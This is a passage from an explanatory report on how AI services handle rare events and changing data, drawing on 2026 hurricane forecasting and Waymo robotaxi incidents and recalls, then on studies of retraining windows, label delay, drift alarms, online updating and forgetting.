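The FourCastNet experiment offers evidence that losing rare cases from the training data matters. Removing a random quarter of the data did no harm, but removing the quarter with the strongest storms ruined the forecasts of Category 5 storms. This evidence is indirect because the experiment removed storms by strength, whereas a retraining window removes cases by age. A longer window keeps more rare cases but also more outdated ones. Developers can avoid this trade-off by storing rare cases separately, as the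 cyclone database behind DeepMind's hurricane model does, but experts curate that database.

New cases may arrive too late to be useful. Suppose the event in the one-in-100,000 example lasts three days and causes 15,000 errors. If the true outcomes take 30 days to arrive, as they can in fraud detection, the first ones arrive almost four weeks after the event has ended. The service can use them only to prepare for the next event of the same kind.

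Hurricanes develop just as quickly. According to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, Isaias, reached hurricane strength on October 7 and struck Florida on October 9. Alet and colleagues tested DeepMind's model after retraining it on data up to the end of the previous year. A model retrained on that schedule could not learn from Isaias until the following season. It could still respond to the storm's current position and surroundings using what it had learned from earlier storms, because each forecast starts from the latest weather conditions.

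### The 2026 hurricane season

In the 2026 season, during one of the strongest El Niño events on record, three hurricanes in the eastern Pacific reached Category 5. A combined measure of storm strength and duration in the eastern and central Pacific reached 359.5, breaking the previous record of 318.

DeepMind's model nevertheless performed very well. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports results up to September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model predicted storms' tracks more accurately than any other publicly available model, and it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% five days ahead. It roughly matched the official forecasts of storm strength, while a weighted blend of several models did better.

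These figures don't include Isaias, which came a month later. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

Forecasters use AI to produce the official forecasts. The center began using AI models in June 2025 and added DeepMind's model to some of its blended forecasts in 2026, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). AI alone therefore did better on track accuracy than people and AI together. However, the model is not a pure AI service, because forecasters decide how to use its output and developers have retrained it.

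Average track error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is, which forecasters value. The center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials need a stable forecast to plan evacuations. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its predicted track jumped from one run to the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

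Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations division, told AFP that specialists decide which models best fit a storm and use live aircraft and satellite data to judge its structure. His account of what people add is plausible, but he works for the organisation that employs them, and the 2026 track results don't show that the specialists' work made the forecasts more accurate on average.

### How both findings can hold

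AI models can fail on record-breaking weather and still excel at predicting hurricane tracks, partly because even a rare storm can follow ordinary winds. Large-scale air currents mostly determine where a cyclone goes, and these are common in the training data. FourCastNet models trained without strong storms predicted tracks about as well as those trained on all the data, but failed to predict the storms' strength.

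Newer models show a similar gap. Chalumeau and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 41 cyclones from 2025. The AI model forecast location better for about 90% of them but still underestimated peak winds. DeepMind's dedicated hurricane model uses the same basic method but also learned from recorded wind speeds. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of maximum wind were on average 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a leading specialised numerical model. Direct training on the rare cases probably explains much of the difference, although the two studies used different storms and reference data.

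The 2026 storms were also less extreme, relative to the training data, than the season's record total suggests. Hurricane Polo, the strongest by central pressure, was the second strongest in the eastern Pacific, behind Patricia in 2015. A model trained on thousands of cyclones from around the world could learn from comparable storms, whereas in the FourCastNet experiment such storms were deliberately left out of the training data.

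The type of forecast also matters. The AI models in the record-breaking study each give a single forecast and learn to minimise squared error, which pushes them towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that 34°C and 40°C are equally likely tomorrow and the record is 38°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 37°C, which is below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 50%. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 40°C. Wessel and colleagues argue that this difference makes the comparison unfair to the AI models.

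In a comparison of ensemble forecasts of record-breaking heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't). The advantage depended partly on the reference data. Results were mixed when measured against ERA5, but the AI ensemble was 10% better at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours when measured against 5,778 weather stations.

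This weakens the case that AI models are generally worse at forecasting record-breaking events, but it doesn't settle whether they can extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. Selecting events because they turned out to be extreme can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often, so they also examined cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES still did better. Zhang and colleagues expect AI ensembles to have similar trouble with unprecedented events because the ensembles learn from the same historical data, and Physics World reports that the team is now testing them. Wessel and colleagues accept that limits on extrapolation may remain. Their results cover only near-ground temperature in one year, so they don't show whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rainfall beyond the historical record.

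## What happened when robotaxis met rare road situations?

Waymo, a self-driving company owned by Alphabet, runs taxis with no driver on board. When a car can't determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote employee. The fleet is therefore a hybrid service, and its record reflects both the software and the staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff answer the cars' questions but don't steer the cars or watch them continuously, and the software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars.

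### The blackout of December 20, 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis already treated dark signals as four-way stops, as human drivers should, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages.

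Just over 800 robotaxis entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco. At first they mostly crossed the dark intersections without trouble. As the outage continued into the evening, more cars sent requests for confirmation, and the staff fell behind in answering them. Cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion.

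The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had 1,593 stoppages. The count covers stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo at first withheld the number as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). If every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, there would have been about one for every four or five successful crossings. The true ratio is unknown because some cars may have been stuck in traffic.

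SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve stalled cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo delayed suspending the service because its protocol was to let passengers finish their trips.

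Experts outside the company initially suspected that the blackout had disabled mobile phone networks and cut the cars off from remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the software might instead have rejected the staff's advice, or that the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo later described a backlog, which fits the poor system best, although a staff shortage could have caused one even with a good system. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

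The blackout is weak evidence that AI mishandles rare inputs, because the cars had a suitable rule for dark signals and usually applied it. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also disputed that the situation was unusual, since California often loses power. The service could not keep up because so many cars needed confirmation from a person at the same time. The software contributed to this, as a human driver would not have needed confirmation.

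Waymo responded by making its cars rely less on remote staff. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals don't need to contact anyone. Remote staff had been too slow to answer the cars, but it was also people who cleared the streets and changed the system. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, which makes it harder to judge how serious the failure was.

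### Flooded roads and construction zones

In 2026, the driving software itself failed in several unusual situations. On April 20, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. A monitor that only flagged unfamiliar inputs would not have solved the problem, because the car had already detected the hazard but responded wrongly.

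Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Because it owns them all, a recall means it changes their software or limits where they can drive. On the day of the incident, it restricted driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. This keeps cars away from flooded roads, a rare situation, without making them better at handling it, and it works only if Waymo can predict where floods will occur. The company was still developing a permanent remedy in May.

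The next recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

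According to the filing, the software in the Bay Area incidents gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Only the second cause resembles the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The first is a fault in how the software weighs one danger against another, and it could occur even if the car recognised the cones perfectly. The filing doesn't specify how much each cause contributed. Roadworks are also common, though the arrangement of signs and cones differs from site to site.

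Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day, probably because they ran the same software. Human drivers misread road closures too, but they don't all have the same faults. But a company can correct a whole fleet quickly. Waymo began updating its cars on June 16 and finished by June 29. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone, although it had reduced its reliance on remote staff after the blackout.

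Cars began returning to freeways on June 25, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or injury. At February's pace of about four million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles in those 40 days, or about two million miles per incident. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, since much of the fleet's driving is on other roads. The June update may have prevented some incidents, but it did not cover every kind of closure the cars met.

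### California's freeway restriction

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driverless operation on the state's freeways, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes two incidents that the department cited. In one, three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, despite the earlier restrictions and fixes. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

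The second incident involved a manoeuvre called a traffic break, in which a patrol car with flashing lights zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to give crews time to clear something from the road. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway. A person who has never seen the manoeuvre can work out the right response from a general understanding of what police are trying to do. People probably handle this rare input better than the AI does, but the evidence is one incident and one driver's experience, not measured error rates.

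Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other situations. In the meantime, the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

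On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways until it finished developing a remedy. The other concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says that this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions but then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. A driver in that position has to remember the last instruction and wait for the next one. Waymo had already finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

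### School buses and wrong advice

Rarity can't explain all of Waymo's failures, because some involved school buses, which pick up children every school day. In December 2025, the company recalled cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after it, which suggests that the fault persisted.

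Remote staff can also cause errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had told the senator that its software can reject such advice, but it did not in this case. More staff would have helped with the delays in remote help during the blackout, but would not necessarily have prevented this error.

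### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than that of human drivers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows Waymo's reported crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
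| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Serious crashes are rare, so the first row is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. The difference is still too large to plausibly be due to chance. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% less common than in the benchmark.

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that the company must submit to the regulator. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. Waymo adjusts the human figures because its cars spend more time in some parts of a city than in others. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%,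 so the correction doesn't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

Outside researchers have also found large reductions in crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. It found that driverless Waymos were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. That measure includes less serious crashes than Waymo's injury figures do, so the two results don't conflict. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the overall driving population. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance,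 the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Jang analyzed what happened in crashes involving driverless cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, not how often crashes occurred. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the two numbers were equal. About half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, which left fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. This weakens comparisons based on injuries to people in cars, but it can't explain the reduction in pedestrian injuries.

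Waymo can have far fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still handle some rare situations badly. The crash figures don't include a blocked ambulance or a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. Waymo's human benchmarks also exclude freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened, and the recall filings include no estimate of how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

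The crash figures come from cars that get remote help, so they don't measure how safe the AI would be alone. Markey's office asked seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, how often remote staff assist their cars, and all seven refused to say.

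## Can a service keep pace by retraining itself?

Waymo's engineers changed the driving software after each failure. A pure AI service has no engineers, but it can retrain itself if the true outcomes of its cases arrive without a person's help, as weather and electricity prices do. It can keep up if outcomes arrive quickly relative to how fast the data change. If they take months or years, the service trains on outdated data and may count cases with no outcome yet as good ones.

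### How much recent data to use

Suppose a service estimates a slowly rising quantity, such as average delivery time, by averaging the last n observations. Each observation is the current mean plus random noise with variance σ², and the mean rises by δ from one observation to the next.

This estimate has two sources of error. Averaging n noisy observations leaves a variance of σ²/n. The observations are also about n/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the current mean by about δn/2. Squaring the lag and adding the variance gives the expected squared error:

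E(n) ≈ σ²/n + δ²n²/4

A longer window reduces the noise but increases the lag. The error is lowest where the derivative, −σ²/n² + δ²n/2, equals zero:

n = (2σ²/δ²)<sup>1/3</sup>

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the best window is about 27 observations. The squared error is then about 0.055, with about 0.037 from noise and 0.018 from lag. If the drift were eight times faster, the best window would be a quarter as long and the squared error four times as large.

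*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the same trade-off for classifiers. Let Δ be the most the distribution can change from one case to the next, and let ν measure how flexible the model is. When the model is trained on the latest r cases, the error from limited data is of order √(ν/r) and the error from drift is of order rΔ. The best r is of order (ν/Δ²)<sup>1/3</sup>, which leaves an error of order (νΔ)<sup>1/3</sup>. A more flexible model needs more cases, so it must be trained on older ones too.

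Earlier methods required Δ in advance, but Mazzetto and Upfal developed an algorithm that works without it. The algorithm starts with the latest case and keeps doubling the window until the results from the longer and shorter windows differ by more than noise would explain. They proved that its error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. The algorithm needs the true outcome of every case in the window, including the latest.

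### What a label delay costs

Now suppose that each outcome arrives 100 observations late. The data in the window are then about 100 + n/2 steps old on average, and the squared error becomes

E(n) ≈ σ²/n + δ²(100 + n/2)²

The delay alone contributes (0.01 × 100)² = 1, which is 18 times the total error without a delay.

| Observations averaged | Squared error, no delay | Squared error, delay of 100 |
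|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 27 | 0.055 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 36 |

The best window shrinks to about 10 observations, but the error is still 1.2. A single up-to-date observation would have an error of 1.0, which is lower than that of an average of any number of delayed ones.

If the drift is perfectly steady, the service can do much better by fitting a straight line to the old outcomes and extending it to the present. With 200 delayed observations, this would cut the error to about 0.065. But if the drift has reversed during the delay, the line will slope in the wrong direction.

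Image classifiers also lose accuracy when labels are late. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models continually on four streams of dated images and held back the labels for 10, 50 or 100 steps. On a stream of 39 million photos, where the model had to predict where each was taken, accuracy was 20.2% with immediate labels and 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. A delay of 10 steps was enough to cause about half of that loss. On portraits from American school yearbooks, the longest delay lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points, although this was an extreme test because the delay lasted a third of the whole stream. Extra computing power recovered only part of the losses.

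### Loans that have not defaulted yet

Loan defaults are harder still, because they happen gradually over years. A two-year-old loan that hasn't defaulted may still default later. If a service counts such loans as good, recent lending will look safer than it is.

Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, measured this effect on US mortgages. They trained classifiers on the data available at the end of each year from 2006 to 2018, then compared the predicted seven-year default rates for the six most recent years of lending with the rates later observed. The table shows the median error as a percentage of the true rate.

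| Outcomes used for training | 2006–2012 | 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults so far, with all other loans counted as good | 66% | 59% |
| Only loans old enough to have final outcomes | 78% | 116% |
| Defaults so far, corrected for each loan's age | 49% | 26% |
| Outcomes that became known only later | 3% | 3% |

The last row shows that the classifiers could have predicted the rates well given the right outcomes. Waiting for final outcomes worked even worse than using incomplete ones, because it meant relying on older loans, and the default rate had changed about tenfold during the housing crisis.

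Incomplete outcomes also cause errors in methods that set their own window by comparing recent loans with older ones. Recent loans show fewer defaults because their outcomes are incomplete, but these methods treat the difference as a real change and discard the older loans, which have the most complete outcomes. Yin and colleagues proved that, with enough data, several such methods keep only the youngest group of loans even when nothing has changed. In their simulations, the error grew to about 80% as the data increased.

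The correction in the third row uses the timing of past defaults. If 1% of a group of loans has defaulted after two years, and older loans had a quarter of their seven-year defaults by that age, the corrected estimate of the group's seven-year default rate is 4%. In a follow-up study with preregistered hypotheses, a correction of this kind reduced classifiers' errors by 73% for small-business loans and by 91% for predictions of whether federal court cases would settle.

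The correction assumes that new loans default at the same speed as old ones. In one of the paper's examples, a group of loans defaults 30% faster than earlier loans, but its seven-year default rate is 10% lower. After two years, the correction estimates that rate as 7% higher. Estimating the group's speed as well would take 58 times as much data for the same precision. A change in speed is therefore hard to distinguish from a change in risk while the loans are young. During the crisis, the corrected predictions were still too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6.

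### A limit on any learning method

Some error under drift is unavoidable, however well a service learns. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, studied a learner that makes T decisions in a row. At step t it chooses an action x and incurs a loss f<sub>t</sub>(x), where the function f<sub>t</sub> can change from step to step. It then receives a noisy signal of which way it should have adjusted the action. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss from choosing the best action at every step.

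The result depends on a variation budget, V<sub>T</sub>, which limits how much the costs can change in total:

Σ<sub>t=2…T</sub> max<sub>x</sub> |f<sub>t</sub>(x) − f<sub>t−1</sub>(x)| ≤ V<sub>T</sub>

The budget allows a few large jumps or many small steps. If the costs are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

V<sub>T</sub><sup>1/3</sup> T<sup>2/3</sup>

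Dividing by T gives an average regret per decision of order (V<sub>T</sub>/T)<sup>1/3</sup>. Ignoring constant factors, the average over a million decisions is 0.01 with a budget of 1 and 0.1 with a budget of 1,000. If the costs never changed, the average would be 0.001. Under steady drift, V<sub>T</sub> grows in proportion to T, so no method can guarantee that average regret falls to zero, however long the service runs.

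Restarting an ordinary learning algorithm every (T/V<sub>T</sub>)<sup>2/3</sup> decisions achieves this rate. In the example with a budget of 1,000, that means restarting every 100 decisions. The budget must be known in advance to set this interval. If the method is set up for a budget of 1 and the true figure is about 32, its guarantee for a million decisions is about ten times weaker than with the right setting. The bound also assumes feedback after every decision, so it doesn't include losses caused by delayed labels. But it describes the worst case within the budget, and a service may do better if the changes follow a predictable pattern.

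### Retraining on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to retrain at fixed intervals. The service collects recent cases with known outcomes and trains a new model on them. The old model stays in use until the new one is ready.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared this approach with others in 3,933 simulated runs. The data were artificial cases, network traffic records and loan records, and the relation between inputs and outcomes changed halfway through each run. Each approach could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and every outcome arrived immediately. The table shows average accuracy after the change.

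| Approach | Artificial data | Network attacks | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |
| Scheduled retraining | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Retraining when errors pass a threshold | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Retraining after a statistical alarm | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Small update after every outcome, no retraining | 77.4% | 96.0% | 71.5% |

Scheduled retraining was the best way to maintain a model that stayed fixed between retrainings, even though about half of the retrainings came before the data changed. But when the artificial data switched back and forth between two states every 1,000 cases, scheduled retraining reached 56.0% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for retraining when errors passed a threshold, although the difference could be due to chance.

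Retraining can also be scheduled more often than the service can complete it. In some runs, training and installing a new model took 520 steps, but a new model was due every 500. The next retraining could not start until the last had finished, so the service missed every other scheduled retraining.

Retraining has helped with real changes in lending too. Rahman and Tabassum compared a loan model that was never updated with one retrained every year on the previous three years of loans. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen loan that defaults than to one that doesn't. Average AUC was 0.608 without updates and 0.661 with yearly retraining. Retraining once in nine years and recalibrating the probabilities twice gave 0.641.

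These results probably overstate what a live service could achieve. The model for 2015 learned from the outcomes of loans issued up to 2014. Because of the long label delay in consumer credit, many of those outcomes would not have been known in time to train it.

### Retraining after an alarm

A service can instead track its errors and retrain when they rise, so that harmless changes in the inputs don't trigger retraining.

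In Dasari's artificial data, the threshold method retrained the service whenever its error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%. The normal rate was about 24%, so random variation often triggered retraining. When retraining was fast, the service on average used up its whole allowance of retrainings before the data changed. With slower retraining, accuracy after a sudden change was 71.7% instead of 49.3%, because random variation used up the allowance less quickly.

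ADWIN, the method behind the statistical alarm, keeps a window of recent errors and splits it into an older and a newer part. It signals a change when the average error of the two parts differs by more than chance is likely to explain. During gradual change the two parts never differed sharply, so ADWIN reacted poorly and used only 30% of its allowance. Rare outcomes led to too many alarms instead. On payment data with 3.5% fraud, false alarms used up the whole allowance in 51 of 54 trial settings.

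Even a correct alarm doesn't establish that retraining is worth its cost. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule: retrain if

P(shift) > cost of retraining needlessly / cost of keeping an outdated model

If retraining costs $2,000 and keeping an outdated model costs $20,000, the service should retrain once the probability that the data have shifted exceeds 10%. The service can apply this rule automatically, but someone has to estimate the costs first.

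In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) forecast how accurate the current model and possible future ones will be, then compare the total cost of retraining with that of waiting. They tested this method on electricity prices, using a model that predicts whether the price will rise or fall.

When one retraining cost as much as getting 90% of a period's predictions wrong, the best schedule was never to retrain. An ADWIN alarm that monitored the outcomes triggered one retraining on average, and the total cost was 22% above the lowest possible. The forecasting method's total cost was within 1% of the lowest possible. When retraining cost a ninth as much, the best schedule retrained between five and six times and reached 83% accuracy. ADWIN still triggered only one retraining, because cost does not affect when it triggers retraining, and accuracy was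 70%. The forecasting method reached 75%. It had the lowest overall cost of the methods tested on six of seven datasets, though its lead was tiny on some of them.

Late outcomes weaken every alarm of this kind. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a service cannot see drift while it waits for outcomes, even though its evidence is already going out of date. The first outcomes to arrive may also be unrepresentative. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that fraudulent payments are discovered quickly, whereas most genuine ones count as genuine only after a fixed period. A service that looks only at recent payments with known outcomes will therefore overestimate fraud. With mortgages, the bias is reversed, and a service will underestimate defaults. When Yin and colleagues corrected the outcomes for the loans' age,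 ADWIN's false alarms about falling default rates dropped from 15 to between 2 and 4, but it also missed more real changes.

### Updating after every outcome

Online updating removes the need to decide when to retrain. After each prediction, the service receives the true outcome and slightly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. The size of the adjustment plays the same role as the length of the window, because large adjustments help the model follow drift quickly but also make it more sensitive to noise.

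In Dasari's tests, online updating worked so well that adding scheduled or triggered retraining made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. On the network data, online updating alone gave 96.0% accuracy after the change, compared with 84.4% for scheduled retraining alone. On the loan data, the advantage was only about one percentage point. All the models were linear, so the result may not apply to large neural networks. It also depends on outcomes being available immediately.

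Fast updating also makes a service more vulnerable to wrong labels. If a faulty sensor corrupts 27 outcomes in a row, the 27-observation window from the first example contains only bad data. A longer window would dilute the fault but follow real drift more slowly. A sudden fault can look just like a sudden change in the world when the service has only the outcomes to go on. Outcomes can also mislead if the service's own decisions have affected them, which a later section discusses.

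### Forgetting

A model that adapts to new data can lose what it learned from old data. In a neural network, the same parameters serve many patterns, so an update that improves one can damage another. If the old pattern no longer appears in training, nothing corrects the damage. The loss matters most when old conditions return. Even on Dasari's loan data, adding scheduled retraining to a model with online updates lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%, because each retraining on a small recent sample erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

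A service can store old cases and mix them into later training. Csaba and colleagues improved on this by choosing the stored cases that most resembled the newest unlabelled images. On photos of landmarks, a 10-step label delay had lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and their method recovered all of it. It was also about twice as accurate as the other methods on a separate set of past images, so it had forgotten less. On the yearbook portraits, however, it recovered almost nothing. Csaba and colleagues attribute this partly to how hard the task is for a model with no prior knowledge of fashion trends. Stored cases can help with a new style only if some of them resemble it.

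Another defence is to keep the parameters that mattered most for earlier data from changing much during retraining. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested one such method, Synaptic Intelligence, on satellite images from different years. On later years, models trained with it reached 80.1% of the accuracy of models trained on those years, compared with 75.9% for ordinary continued training. A-GEM, which also aims to preserve earlier learning, reached only 42.9%. Methods that protect old knowledge can therefore perform well or badly on new data.

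### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, without using any true outcomes. In a common version called TENT, the service makes predictions for a new batch of inputs and measures the entropy of those predictions, −Σ p log p. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers and zero when it gives one answer 100%. To lower the entropy, the service adjusts the parameters that rescale signals inside the network.

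This can help if the inputs have changed but the right answers haven't, for example when a new camera makes every image darker. It relies on most of the model's predictions already being right. In the earlier fraud example, the model gave flagged payments an 80% chance of being fraudulent, but the true figure had fallen to 10%. Reducing entropy would push the model's estimate towards 100%.

Repeated adaptation can also make a model collapse into giving the same answer for every input. A model that labels every image "cat" with complete confidence has zero entropy, the best possible score on this measure.

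Csaba and colleagues tested four test-time adaptation methods to make up for late labels. Adapting the main model badly disrupted its later training, so they adapted a fresh copy for each batch. In three of the four image streams, even the best method did worse than simply training on the late labels. In the stream of photo locations, a 10-step delay lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and adaptation lowered it by about another 3.9. Adaptation helped only on the yearbook portraits, by up to 1.7 points.

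They suggest that the test broke two of the methods' assumptions: that the model has finished training and performs well, and that the new data stay the same long enough to provide a good sample. If a service's data keep changing, the second assumption is likely to fail. But the comparison dates from 2023 and gave every method the same computing budget, so newer methods or larger budgets might do better.

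A service can also use its own predictions as labels, which is called pseudo-labelling. In the fraud example, the model would label the new payments by its old rule and then relearn it. With equal computing power, pseudo-labelling did worse on photo locations and landmarks than training on the late labels, and made little difference on the other two streams.

### Slow adaptation or harder data?

When accuracy falls, the service may be adapting too slowly, or the task may have become harder for any model. Iovine and colleagues separate the two by comparing an old model with one trained on data from the period in question. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, the ratio is

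g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

A ratio of 1 means retraining would bring no gain. In the yearbook data, a model trained around 1970 was 99% accurate on portraits from its own period but only 77% accurate on those from the following years. Its average ratio was about 0.9, which implies freshly trained models would have reached only about 86%. Roughly 9 of the 22 percentage points lost were therefore due to the model's age, and the other 13 to harder portraits.

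The same paper uses the ratio to measure how long a model remains useful. On the satellite images, a model with ordinary continued training stayed above 60% of a fresh model's accuracy for an average of 5.1 years after its last update. The 60% threshold is lenient, and a stricter one would give a shorter time. A second measure is the time until accuracy changes by more than random fluctuation would explain. Its average of 6.4 years mostly reflects the length of the test, which followed each model for only six years and recorded a 7 when no such change appeared, as happened in eight of ten cases.

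Both measures require labelled data from the later period. If labels take a long time to arrive, a live service can calculate how far it has fallen behind only once it has them, and it could then use the same labels to retrain.

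## How much accuracy do deployed models lose over time?

Retraining is worth its cost only if an old model has become clearly worse than a new one would be. Broad studies that tested models on data from after their training period found average losses from almost nothing to about 18 percentage points, depending on the task, the type of model and how much time had passed. Nearly all of these figures compare a model with its own past performance, so they don't show whether people would have done better on the later cases.

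### Simulated deployments

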